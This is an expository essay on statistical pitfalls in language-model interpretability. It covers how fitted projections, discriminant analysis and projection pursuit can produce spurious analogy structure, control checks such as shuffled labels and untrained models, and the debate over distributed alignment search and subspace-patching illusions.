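In five middle layers, they also doubled the final separator's component along the three best-fitting directions. This changed the answer in at least 96% of prompts in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, compared with 1% to 25% for changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting directions. Gemma 3 was less sensitive, and its answers changed only 9% of the time when the task was to name a product's maker. These directions clearly affect the older models' answers, but changing an answer is easier than changing it to the right word for a different question. The equation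 also has freely fitted weights and applies to one direction at a time, so a good fit doesn't mean the predicted vector is nearest to the correct answer.

### Features that change slowly

Sparse autoencoders normally treat each token separately. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds the assumption that meaning changes more slowly through a text than grammar or spelling does. For example, a passage about gardening stays on that topic while the part of speech changes from word to word.

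The method divides the autoencoder's features into a high-level group and a low-level group. It trains the high-level features to reconstruct as much of the hidden state as they can, and the low-level features to reconstruct the rest. Another loss term makes the high-level features similar for nearby tokens and different for tokens from other texts. If this term rewarded only similarity, it could be minimized by making the high-level features identical for every token.

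In the paper's plots, the high-level features recover semantics and context, and the low-level features recover syntax. The low-level features have no smoothness constraint, so they capture whatever the high-level features leave unexplained.

Dividing the features in advance is crude because their timescales vary by degree. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead proposes learning a separate timescale for each feature. It reports that even the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders persist longer in natural text than in shuffled text, so some of this structure exists without special training.

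### What each method assumes about meaning

These methods would split the hidden state for "Athens" quite differently because each uses a different proxy for meaning.

Temporal autoencoders use slowly changing features to represent meaning. In a sentence about Athens and Greece, the slow features would represent Greece, travel or history, which both words share. Whether a word names a capital or a country changes from one word to the next, so that information would probably end up in the fast features, along with spelling. The slow features are therefore useful for finding the topic of a passage but poorly suited to subtracting Greece from Athens.

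Huang and Hahn's neighbour-distance method separates whatever varies independently, without using a definition of meaning. It can separate position and topic from the word because they can vary while the word stays the same. But a word's spelling and meaning are both fixed once we know that the word is "Athens", for example, so the method has no basis for putting them in different subspaces. A subspace for the current token would therefore probably contain the mixture of spelling and meaning that makes analogies fail.

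Xu and colleagues select information that persists across layers. This should exclude details that the model uses only briefly, but it would keep anything that persists. Lee and Vijayan select information that makes an answer predictable, which could include the answer's position in the prompt.

Invariance is the only one of these assumptions that could separate spelling from meaning directly, because translating a word changes its spelling but preserves its meaning. Opiełka and colleagues applied it to relations, but a researcher could run the same similarity analysis on single words, labelling a pair 1 if the two words are translations of each other. Pairing English with Chinese or Arabic would make a much better test than pairing it with French or Spanish. "Athens" is "Athènes" in French and "Atenas" in Spanish, so a head that copies only spelling would score well on the names of capitals.

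## How a projection chosen afterwards can create the pattern it shows

If we choose a projection using a set of word pairs and then test the arithmetic on the same pairs, we can get a perfect score even when we paired the words at random. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions and a typical test has a few dozen pairs, so the pairs nearly always form parallelograms in some subspace.

### Perfect parallelograms from random pairs

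Take m word pairs and call their differences δ₁ = a₁ − b₁, δ₂ = a₂ − b₂ and so on. Suppose the differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. We can then make them all equal:

1. Subtract the first difference from each of the others, which gives m − 1 vectors: δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₁, up to δₘ − δ₁.
2. Let U be the subspace that these vectors span. It has m − 1 dimensions.
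3. Let P be the orthogonal projection that removes everything in U.

Since δᵢ − δ₁ lies in U, P(δᵢ − δ₁) = 0, and so Pδᵢ = Pδ₁ for every pair.

The trick would be worthless if all the projected differences were zero, but they can't be. If Pδ₁ were zero, δ₁ would lie in U, so for some numbers cᵢ we would have

δ₁ = Σ cᵢ(δᵢ − δ₁), or (1 + Σ cᵢ) δ₁ = Σ cᵢ δᵢ

Independence requires every cᵢ to be zero and 1 + Σ cᵢ to be zero as well, which is impossible.

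For example, suppose banana − Tuesday is (1, 0, 0) and carpet − Norway is (0, 1, 0). Removing the direction (−1, 1, 0) turns both differences into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the analogy "banana is to Tuesday as carpet is to Norway" holds exactly after the projection.

With 30 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the projection removes only 29 dimensions, or 0.7% of the space. All 870 analogy questions that we can form from the pairs are then exact, with zero parallelogram loss. The right answer is at distance zero from the query, so it ranks first even if the test allows the operands as answers. The projection keeps all 60 words distinct if their vectors are linearly independent. Thirty is a realistic number of pairs, since Feucht and colleagues count 30 countries in the 2013 currency task. They count 197 in a later task, which would still require removing less than 5% of the dimensions.

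This doesn't contradict the earlier proof about opposites. If a list contains both (possible, impossible) and (impossible, possible), one difference is the negative of the other, so the two differences aren't linearly independent and the construction fails.

### Why a new pair exposes the trick

Suppose the 30 differences are perpendicular and have length 1, as is roughly true of random pairs in a large space. The shared offset after the projection is then their average, which has length 1/√30, or 0.18. The difference for a new random pair is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones, so the projection barely changes it. Adding the shared offset to the new b' gives a query that is 0.18 from b' and 1.02 from the right answer. The arithmetic therefore fails, because the nearest word is b'.

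Even when the relation is real, fitting can produce a perfect score on the fitted pairs without helping on new ones. In the earlier noise model, the right answer was closer to the query than b' only if the squared length of the meaning offset exceeded the noise in a pair's difference. The squared length was 100 and the noise was 819. Removing 29 dimensions takes the fitted pairs from mostly wrong to entirely right, but it lowers the noise in a new pair only to about 813, still far above 100.

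A fitted projection also helps new pairs if the interference lies in a few directions. If all of it lay in ten directions, 30 pairs would be enough to find them, and projecting them out would remove the interference from every other pair. The score on the fitted pairs is perfect whether or not the interference lies in a few directions, so we can only tell by testing new pairs.

We also have to hold out pairs rather than questions. The task on well-known capitals has 23 pairs and 506 questions. Fitting a projection to the 22 questions that link the first pair to each of the others makes all 23 differences equal, so the other 484 questions become exact too. A researcher who fitted on those 22 and tested on the rest would seem to have an excellent held-out result, even though the test contained no new words.

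### Discriminant analysis and class collapse

Linear discriminant analysis can produce an even more extreme version of this. Consider four vectors:

- A = (1, 1, 1)
- B = (1, −1, −1)
- C = (−1, 1, −1)
- D = (−1, −1, 1)

Along the first axis, A and B are both at 1, while C and D are both at −1. The second axis groups A with C and B with D, and the third groups A with D and B with C. So however we divide the four vectors into two pairs, projecting onto one of these axes maps each pair to a single point and keeps the two points apart.

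The same thing happens with n examples in k classes if the vectors are in general position and have at least n − 1 dimensions. The examples vary around their overall average in n − 1 dimensions, but around their own class averages in only n − k. That leaves k − 1 dimensions in which the classes differ but members of the same class are identical. In those dimensions, the denominator of LDA's ratio J(w) is zero. For instance, with ten relations and 30 pairs in each, the differences vary in 299 dimensions overall and 290 within relations, so nine dimensions give perfect clusters.

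This count doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. If we assign the 300 pairs to ten arbitrary groups, we get nine dimensions of perfect clusters again. Software usually avoids the zero denominator by adding a small constant to the variances or by first reducing the number of dimensions. This can keep the clusters from collapsing completely, but they may still be tighter than they would be for new examples.

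### Any picture from enough dimensions

The four vectors above are one case of a general result. *High dimensionality* (Pires and Branco, 2019) proves that if any n points in general position have at least n − 1 dimensions, rescaling the space to remove all correlations makes every point equally far from every other, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The rescaled points therefore contain no evidence of clusters or outliers.

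They also prove that for any arrangement of n points in a plane that don't all lie on one line, some orthogonal projection of such data reproduces it, apart from shifting, stretching or slanting the whole picture. They demonstrate this with 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels. The capitals task has even more dimensions per point, with 46 words and 4,096 dimensions in a Llama-2-7b state, so we could find a projection in which the words form a letter of the alphabet. Parallel lines from countries to capitals in a plot are therefore no evidence of a relation if someone searched for a projection that makes them parallel.

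The problem can persist even when there are more examples than dimensions. If the data are n points of pure noise in p dimensions, the best projection onto a line reproduces, on average, p/(n − 1) of the variance in any pattern we choose for the points. For 62 examples, that is 98% with 60 dimensions and 16% with ten. Pires and Branco looked for a projection that separated 40 tumours from 22 samples of normal tissue, and could still see the separation with only ten randomly selected genes. But tumours and normal tissue probably do differ in gene activity, so this example mixes a real difference with an artefact.

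Their test of outlier detection is cleaner. One method flagged 10 of the 40 tumours as outliers. They then simulated 500 data sets from normal distributions with the same averages and covariances. The method flagged a median of 12 of the 40 simulated tumours, when its settings should have produced about one. With five genes instead of 2,000, the count fell close to the expected number.

### Structure found in pure noise

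Projection pursuit is a family of methods that search for interesting projections of high-dimensional data without using labels. The researcher chooses a score for how interesting a projection is, usually how far the projected data depart from a normal distribution, and a computer looks for the direction with the highest score.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied what a search over projections can find in pure Gaussian noise. Every projection looks Gaussian when there are far more data points than dimensions. But when there are far more dimensions than points, we can find a direction along which the data follow almost any distribution we choose, including two sharply separated clusters.

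We can see why by building the direction ourselves. Suppose there are n points in d dimensions, each coordinate is independent noise with variance 1, and we want point i to land at the value gᵢ. Multiply each point by its gᵢ, add up the results and divide by d:

z = (g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + gₙxₙ) / d

The dot product of a point with itself is about d, and its dot products with the other points are comparatively small. So xᵢ · z is roughly gᵢ, and a small correction to z makes it exact. The squared length of z is about (g₁² + … + gₙ²)/d. If this is below 1, we can give z a length of 1 by adding a vector perpendicular to all the points, which leaves every xᵢ · z unchanged.

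Given 46 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, we could choose a direction along which 23 of them project to about +9.4 and the other 23 to about −9.4. The same points would have a standard deviation of 1 along a typical direction, so the two clusters would be about 19 standard deviations apart, with no variation inside either one.

*Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) presents the theorem as encouraging because it guarantees that some projection will show different types of cell as separate clusters. But the theorem also guarantees a projection with separate clusters even when the types don't exist.

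In between, where the number of points is a fixed multiple of the number of dimensions, projections of noise can produce some distributions but not others. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study which ones are possible. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) examines which of them an efficient algorithm can find. Computability matters in practice because a projection can mislead people only if someone can compute it. LDA and the construction at the start of this section meet that condition easily, since both need only ordinary linear algebra.

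### Misleading principal components

Principal component analysis doesn't use labels or search for a chosen shape, so it is harder to misuse in this way. But its plots can still contain shapes that mean little.

For example, suppose we take one token's hidden states at the input and after each of 32 layers, and plot the 33 states on their first two principal components. Each layer adds a vector to the hidden state, and we can suppose that these vectors are random, independent and the same size. In a space with enough dimensions, the position on the first component follows half a cosine wave from the first state to the last, and the position on the second follows a full wave. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, the 33 states lie on a parabola. The two components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance. The plot would look like a smooth path that turns around halfway through the model. The turn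 comes only from adding up random steps, but someone could easily mistake it for a change in how the model processes the token.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents a misleading result from principal components in a language model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

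The language-model version used BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and computed the principal components at every layer. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). The model was untrained, so these components couldn't reflect an understanding of sentiment. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these correlations. If we test 100 components unrelated to sentiment, about five will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

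### Held-out words and relations

A held-out test can catch most of these artefacts, but what it rules out depends on what we hold out.

Holding out words shows whether the projection works for words that weren't used to choose it. For example, we could fit a projection on 18 of the 23 capital pairs and test it on the other five. Those five pairs give only 20 questions among themselves, so we would have to repeat the split many times and average the results. A projection that turns random pairs into perfect parallelograms would fail this test.

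Even if a projection passes, it may contain only a direction that separates countries from capitals and a few that separate regions of the world. To claim that it isolates meaning in general, we have to hold out whole relations, for instance by fitting it on capitals and currencies and testing it on family words. This is especially important for LDA, which keeps at most nine dimensions when fitted on ten relations. If none of the ten involves family words, nothing in the fitting favors the dimensions that distinguish "uncle" from "aunt".

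### Shuffled pairings and random subspaces

To measure how well a method scores when there is no relation to find, we can shuffle the capitals so that each country has the wrong one, then run the whole method again, including fitting the projection. If we only score the shuffled pairs on a projection fitted to the true pairs, they will do badly even if the projection is an artefact. When we refit the projection to the shuffled pairs, both versions of the construction at the start of this section score 100%, which exposes the artefact.

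*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends tests of this form and gives a formula for the p-value after B randomized runs:

p = (1 + number of randomized runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 runs, the lowest possible value is about 0.048, so even a small number of repeats can be informative.

We can test another explanation, that discarding dimensions helps no matter which ones we discard, by using a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. In theory, a random projection shouldn't help, because it reduces meaning and noise alike. Projecting from 4,096 dimensions to 256 shrinks all squared distances to about one-sixteenth, give or take 9%, so the arithmetic should work about as well as on the raw states, or slightly worse.

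Any fitted projection should outperform a random one on the data used to fit it. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) proves that, under fairly general conditions, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to normal, whatever structure the data contain. A random direction is therefore a weak baseline for judging a fitted one.

### Control tasks

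*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) develops a related check for probes. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For instance, "run" might be labeled an adjective in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and much of its success could come from memorization. A probe that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points and would be better evidence about the hidden states.

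In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. The second layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy on parts of speech as random representations did. Its selectivity was much higher, so the control task showed a difference that accuracy alone did not.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that fixing one label per word in the control task removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, and states that identify words clearly can lower a probe's selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020),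 in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, a number that rises when the probe has to memorize them.

For word arithmetic, the equivalent is an invented relation between randomly chosen words, such as (banana, Tuesday) and (carpet, Norway). An invented relation also removes the general difference between countries and capitals, which shuffling the capitals keeps. The fitted projection from the start of the section would have a selectivity of zero, because it scores 100% on both real and invented relations.

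### Untrained models

A method can also find real structure that training did not produce. Even a transformer with random weights receives different vectors for different tokens, and its layers preserve much of that information. Comparing a trained model with a random one shows how much structure training adds.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

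- the normal trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random ones of a similar size;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word looked different each time it appeared.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder and used it to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the features of the random models scored similarly to those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only the version with fresh noise scored close to chance.

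Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. This suggests that the explanations of features in the random models were often correct but trivial, such as "the word 'boat'". The comparison also depends on the measure, since this one distinguished the trained models from the random ones while another score barely did.

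*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares linear probes on trained models with the same probes on 100 randomized copies.

| Task | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomized copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All layers do much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Most of the apparent effect is here | Only the middle layers are better |
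| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Token embeddings alone do much better | The final layers are better |

In the test of places, the randomized copies kept their trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this only to 38%. So the embeddings of place names carry a good deal of geographical information before the layers process them, although the trained layers added some.

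Both kinds of random model would be useful for testing word arithmetic. If a method forms parallelograms in a model whose weights are all random, the parallelograms do not reflect learned meaning. If it forms them only when the random model keeps trained embeddings, the relation may already be present in those embeddings. The second outcome seems more likely for plurals than for capitals, because GPT-2's embeddings were inconsistent for encyclopedic relations.

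### In defence of exploration

Researchers still have reason to look for projections, because they could otherwise miss real structure. *Projection pursuit*, an introduction to the method, takes data with two clearly separate clusters in a plane, adds eight coordinates of noise, and rotates the ten-dimensional result at random. None of the 45 plots of one coordinate against another showed the clusters, although a plane that shows them existed by construction.

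*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) lists the theorems above as objections to projection pursuit, but argues that imposing some structure on the data can get around them. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies one such remedy, restricting the search to a smaller subspace when we know beforehand that the rest contains only noise. Pires and Branco also recommend reducing the number of dimensions before applying traditional methods, rather than abandoning them.

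*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses rather than test them. I think we should treat Li and colleagues' finding that the first principal component of word differences in Gemma-2-2b mainly tracks word length as exploratory. They found it by looking, but it leads to a clear prediction about any new set of words, which anyone can check by counting letters. The claim that these directions hold meaning is much harder to check unless it comes with a prediction about new words or relations.

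### Choices that also count as fitting

A researcher can also fit the data without training anything, by trying several settings and reporting the best. Suppose a method has no effect and each layer gives an independent test with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in 32 layers is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the true figure would be lower, but also trying different ranks, numbers of heads and fixed phrases would raise it.

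Choosing which example to display is also a form of selection. Random guessing among the 46 words in the capitals task would get about 11 of the 506 questions right, and any of those 11 would make a convincing diagram. With raw Llama-2-7b states, accuracy is 47%, which gives about 238 correct answers to choose from.

One good remedy is to choose all the settings on some relations and test them, unchanged, on others. Another is to repeat the choice of settings in every shuffled run. If the real result uses the best of 32 layers, each shuffled result should also use its own best layer, so that both benefit equally from the selection.

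Baek and Tegmark limited their choices when they measured parallelogram loss. They used the middle layer of every model instead of the layer with the best result, and checked that the improvement in the larger models held for other numbers of PCA dimensions. But they tested only single-token words, so the result may not apply to names like Athens.

### Applying the safeguards

The table compares how the main methods chose their directions and which checks support them.

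| Method | How the researchers chose the directions | Relevant checks |
|---|---|---|
| Concept lens (Feucht and colleagues) | By how well heads copy names, in a separate experiment | Token lens; sum of all heads; lower ranks |
| Discriminant analysis (Li and colleagues) | From the relation labels of the word pairs | Comparison between layers |
| PCA to 20 dimensions (Baek and Tegmark) | From the variance of the states, without relation labels | Other numbers of dimensions |
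| Removing centroids (Acevedo and colleagues) | From averages of other sentences with the same syntax or meaning | Random centroids |
| Subspace shared by layers (Xu and colleagues) | From agreement between layers on the same objects | Shuffled objects; random subspaces; held-out objects for one step |

The concept lens is the least open to this objection. Feucht and colleagues chose its heads without using analogies, so every analogy question is a held-out test of that choice. As noted earlier, the choice of layer could hardly explain the gain on capitals. The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the fixed phrases, but they used only four for all 14 of the 2013 tasks, and nine tasks share the same phrase.

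Separate clusters of countries and capitals can't explain the result either, because a guess among the capitals would rarely be right, so shuffling the pairs would add little.

It would be more useful to test whether the particular directions matter. Besides trying 80 random heads from the same layers, one could rotate the hidden states at random before applying the lens. The lens would then stretch and shrink the space by the same amounts, but along arbitrary directions. If accuracy on capitals dropped to around the 47% of the raw states, the improvement would be due to the directions that the copying heads read. The rotation takes almost no extra computation, since it can use the saved states. This control wouldn't work for LDA, because LDA fitted to the rotated states would find the same directions in their new positions.

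Testing an untrained Llama-2-7b would further check the whole procedure, including the ranking of the heads. Feucht and colleagues don't report this test, but I would be surprised if the untrained model came close to 80%, because nothing has trained its heads to read the directions that link capitals to countries.

A pattern found with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is weaker evidence, because LDA fits the projection to the relation labels. Li and colleagues tested for this kind of artefact elsewhere in the same paper, where they claimed that sparse autoencoder features active in the same documents also lie close together. The real results were 954 standard deviations away from a control with shuffled cluster labels and 74 away from one with random feature vectors. The parallelograms need the same kind of control, with LDA refitted to every shuffled set of labels, as well as a held-out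 test.

The number of dimensions is also a concern for the subspace that Xu and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. With 1,854 objects and 8,192 dimensions, an unrestricted linear map could make every layer agree perfectly on any set of coordinates, even with the objects shuffled. Many dimensions passed their shuffling test, so their fit must have been restricted enough for the shuffled layers to disagree. This is good evidence that the layers share something, but the test can't show whether it is meaning.

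## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

Tests with held-out words and shuffled labels can show that a subspace contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are both 1 for capital cities and 0 for countries, and the later layers read only the second. A probe would do equally well with either coordinate, and so would word arithmetic. To tell them apart, we have to change each coordinate and check whether the model's output changes, which could happen only with the second.

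The concept lens has the same gap. Disabling the concept heads damages translation, which shows that Llama-2-7b uses what those heads copy, but not that it ever adds or subtracts the vectors for Athens and Greece. The model also may not rely on the cleanest subspace, because the heads that represent a relation most consistently across formats are mostly not the ones that most affect the answer.

### Subspace patching

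Ordinary activation patching replaces the whole output of a component. Subspace patching replaces only the part inside a chosen subspace. For a single direction v of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

The component along v now comes from A, and everything perpendicular to v still comes from B. For a larger subspace, we do the same for each of the mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

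For example, let A be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B be "The Colosseum is in". If the patch makes the model complete B with "Paris", the subspace seems to hold the landmark's location in a form that later layers use. Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces this way, but had found them without looking at the model's output.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the effect of the patch to find the subspace. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm that the network might follow, then searches for the subspace where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables.

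One of the standard tests gives a network four objects and asks whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value. A natural algorithm works out both truth values and compares them. To look for the first one, DAS does the following:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and start with some rotation of the layer's activations.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the first k coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
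3. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if its variable had the value from the source.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's answer match, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Suppose the base is red, red, blue, green. The first two objects match and the last two don't, so the answer is "no". If the first two objects in the source don't match, swapping in the source's truth value for the first pair makes both truth values false, and the answer should change to "yes".

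When there are several variables, the rotated state has a block of coordinates for each one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an additional block for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour in question.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network and the algorithm. Geiger and co-workers found perfect alignments for a simple equality task and for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another). However, they could break the entailment subspace down into parts that represented the identities of the words, which they could not do with the equality subspace.

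In the original method, the researcher has to guess k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that learns k along with the rotation, and applies it to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model.

Linear discriminant analysis fits a projection to labels, whereas DAS fits one to the model's own output. DAS can still be wrong about whether the model uses the subspace, even though a subspace the model ignored would have no effect on its output. DAS has many parameters, so it can overfit as other fitted projections do, and it can also fail in a way that held-out data won't reveal.

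### How a patch can create its own effect

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) say that a patch works only if the direction's value differs between the two inputs and changing that value can affect the output. They point out that a direction can meet each condition through a different component.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 2 on input A and −2 on input B, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on both inputs, but the output depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Now patch from A into B along the equal mixture of the two, v = (1, 1)/√2:

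- The component along v is 2/√2, or 1.41, on A and −1.41 on B, a difference of 2.83.
- Multiplying 2.83 by v gives (2, 2).
- Adding this to B's activations, (−2, 0), gives (0, 2).

The patch changes the output because it moves the dormant coordinate from 0 to 2. Patching along the first coordinate alone gives (2, 0), which has no effect because no later component uses that coordinate. Patching along the second, dormant coordinate alone changes nothing because both inputs have the same value there. The mixture of the two therefore seems to carry the information from input to output, even though neither coordinate does.

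An optimizer will tend to find this mixture. Along the direction (cos θ, sin θ), the patch moves the dormant coordinate by 4 cos θ sin θ = 2 sin 2θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, where the two coordinates have equal weight.

Makelov and colleagues also built a small network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we patch in the third value from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5. But patching along the direction that mixes the first two values equally also gives 5, because it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

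Feed-forward activations have many dimensions in which this effect can occur. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 non-linear units, and a matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The activations can therefore vary along at least 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions without affecting any later computation.

### Names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the task that Huang and Hahn also used, in which John gives a drink to Mary and GPT-2 Small has to supply Mary's name. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the giver's name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but does little for this task.

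They used DAS to learn two directions that were each supposed to hold the position of the giver's name, one among that layer's units and the other in the residual stream after layer 8. Without DAS, they also calculated the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names.

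The table gives two measures of the patch's success. The first is the percentage by which the patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, so 100% means the scores became equal. The second is how often the model's answer switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All units in the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
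| DAS direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Attention direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the feed-forward layer's direction that no later component reads, the direction lost most of its effect. If the layer normally passed on the position through this direction, removing an unread part shouldn't have mattered so much. Replacing all the layer's activations slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, which also suggests that the layer doesn't normally pass on the position.

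The disconnected and remaining parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the two-coordinate example, where an equal mixture gives each part a length of 0.71. The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

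The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. Its cosine with the attention direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. But it switched more answers than replacing the whole hidden state did, so DAS can find a direction with a larger effect than the natural difference between two inputs. A large effect alone is therefore a poor measure of how faithfully a subspace represents what the model does.

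### Facts in GPT2-XL

In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change facts in GPT2-XL, for instance to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained one direction in a feed-forward layer for each pair of facts. The patches often succeeded, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated their effect, and replacing the whole layer's activations had little effect.

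Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to the output weights of one feed-forward layer. Hase and co-workers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing activations along a single direction closely approximates ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part of that direction, these changes barely raised the probability of the new answer. A successful edit may therefore create a new pathway through a layer, so it is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

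### Why hidden states are a safer place to patch

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because all the information at a token position has to pass through it. No earlier component can bypass the patch, whereas a signal can travel around a feed-forward layer. They also found no subspace after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that has no effect on any later component, so every part of a direction there can affect at least one of them.

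This partly protects word arithmetic, which uses hidden states from the residual stream. But a direction that some later component reads may be irrelevant to the heads that perform a particular task, so Makelov and colleagues repeated their test using only the part of the direction that the name-copying heads read. We can run that check only if we already know which heads matter.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

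In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard the effects as facts about how the network represents information, and they object to Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion and to the experiments.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test rejects good directions. In the three-value network, everyone agrees the third value carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the second has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they patch from input 5 into input 1 using only (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. By Makelov and colleagues' standard, the third value would be an illusion too.

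However, this result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45, while a patch along a subspace uses a vector of length 1. If we lengthen the vector to 1, the output rises to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that lengthening it, as the original code does, would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The misleading direction also passes the test, because the output depends on only one direction in the three-value space. So we can't tell from this small network whether the test works in a real layer with hundreds of output dimensions.

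The broader argument doesn't depend on that calculation. Different inputs move a layer's activations along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect these to be perpendicular to every direction that doesn't affect later components. A useful direction will therefore often have a disconnected part, and so will the changes that ordinary activation patching makes.

Wu and colleagues add that a network can have several correct descriptions. If we rotate the first two hidden values of the small network by 45 degrees, the output becomes x − x + x, and the supposedly misleading direction carries one of the copies of x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in this example, but argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

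In the names experiment, the patch switches 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 Small solves the task 91.6% of the time. DAS reached about 85% on a reasoning task in Alpaca, even on data unlike the training examples. Wu and colleagues also criticize the gap measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the gap without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often share a signal. They argued that a component that consistently removes half of the gap is therefore important, since three such components together would switch the answer.

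Wu and colleagues object that the facts experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so it will probably not work for any other fact, and they would expect many directions to produce that answer. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on others.

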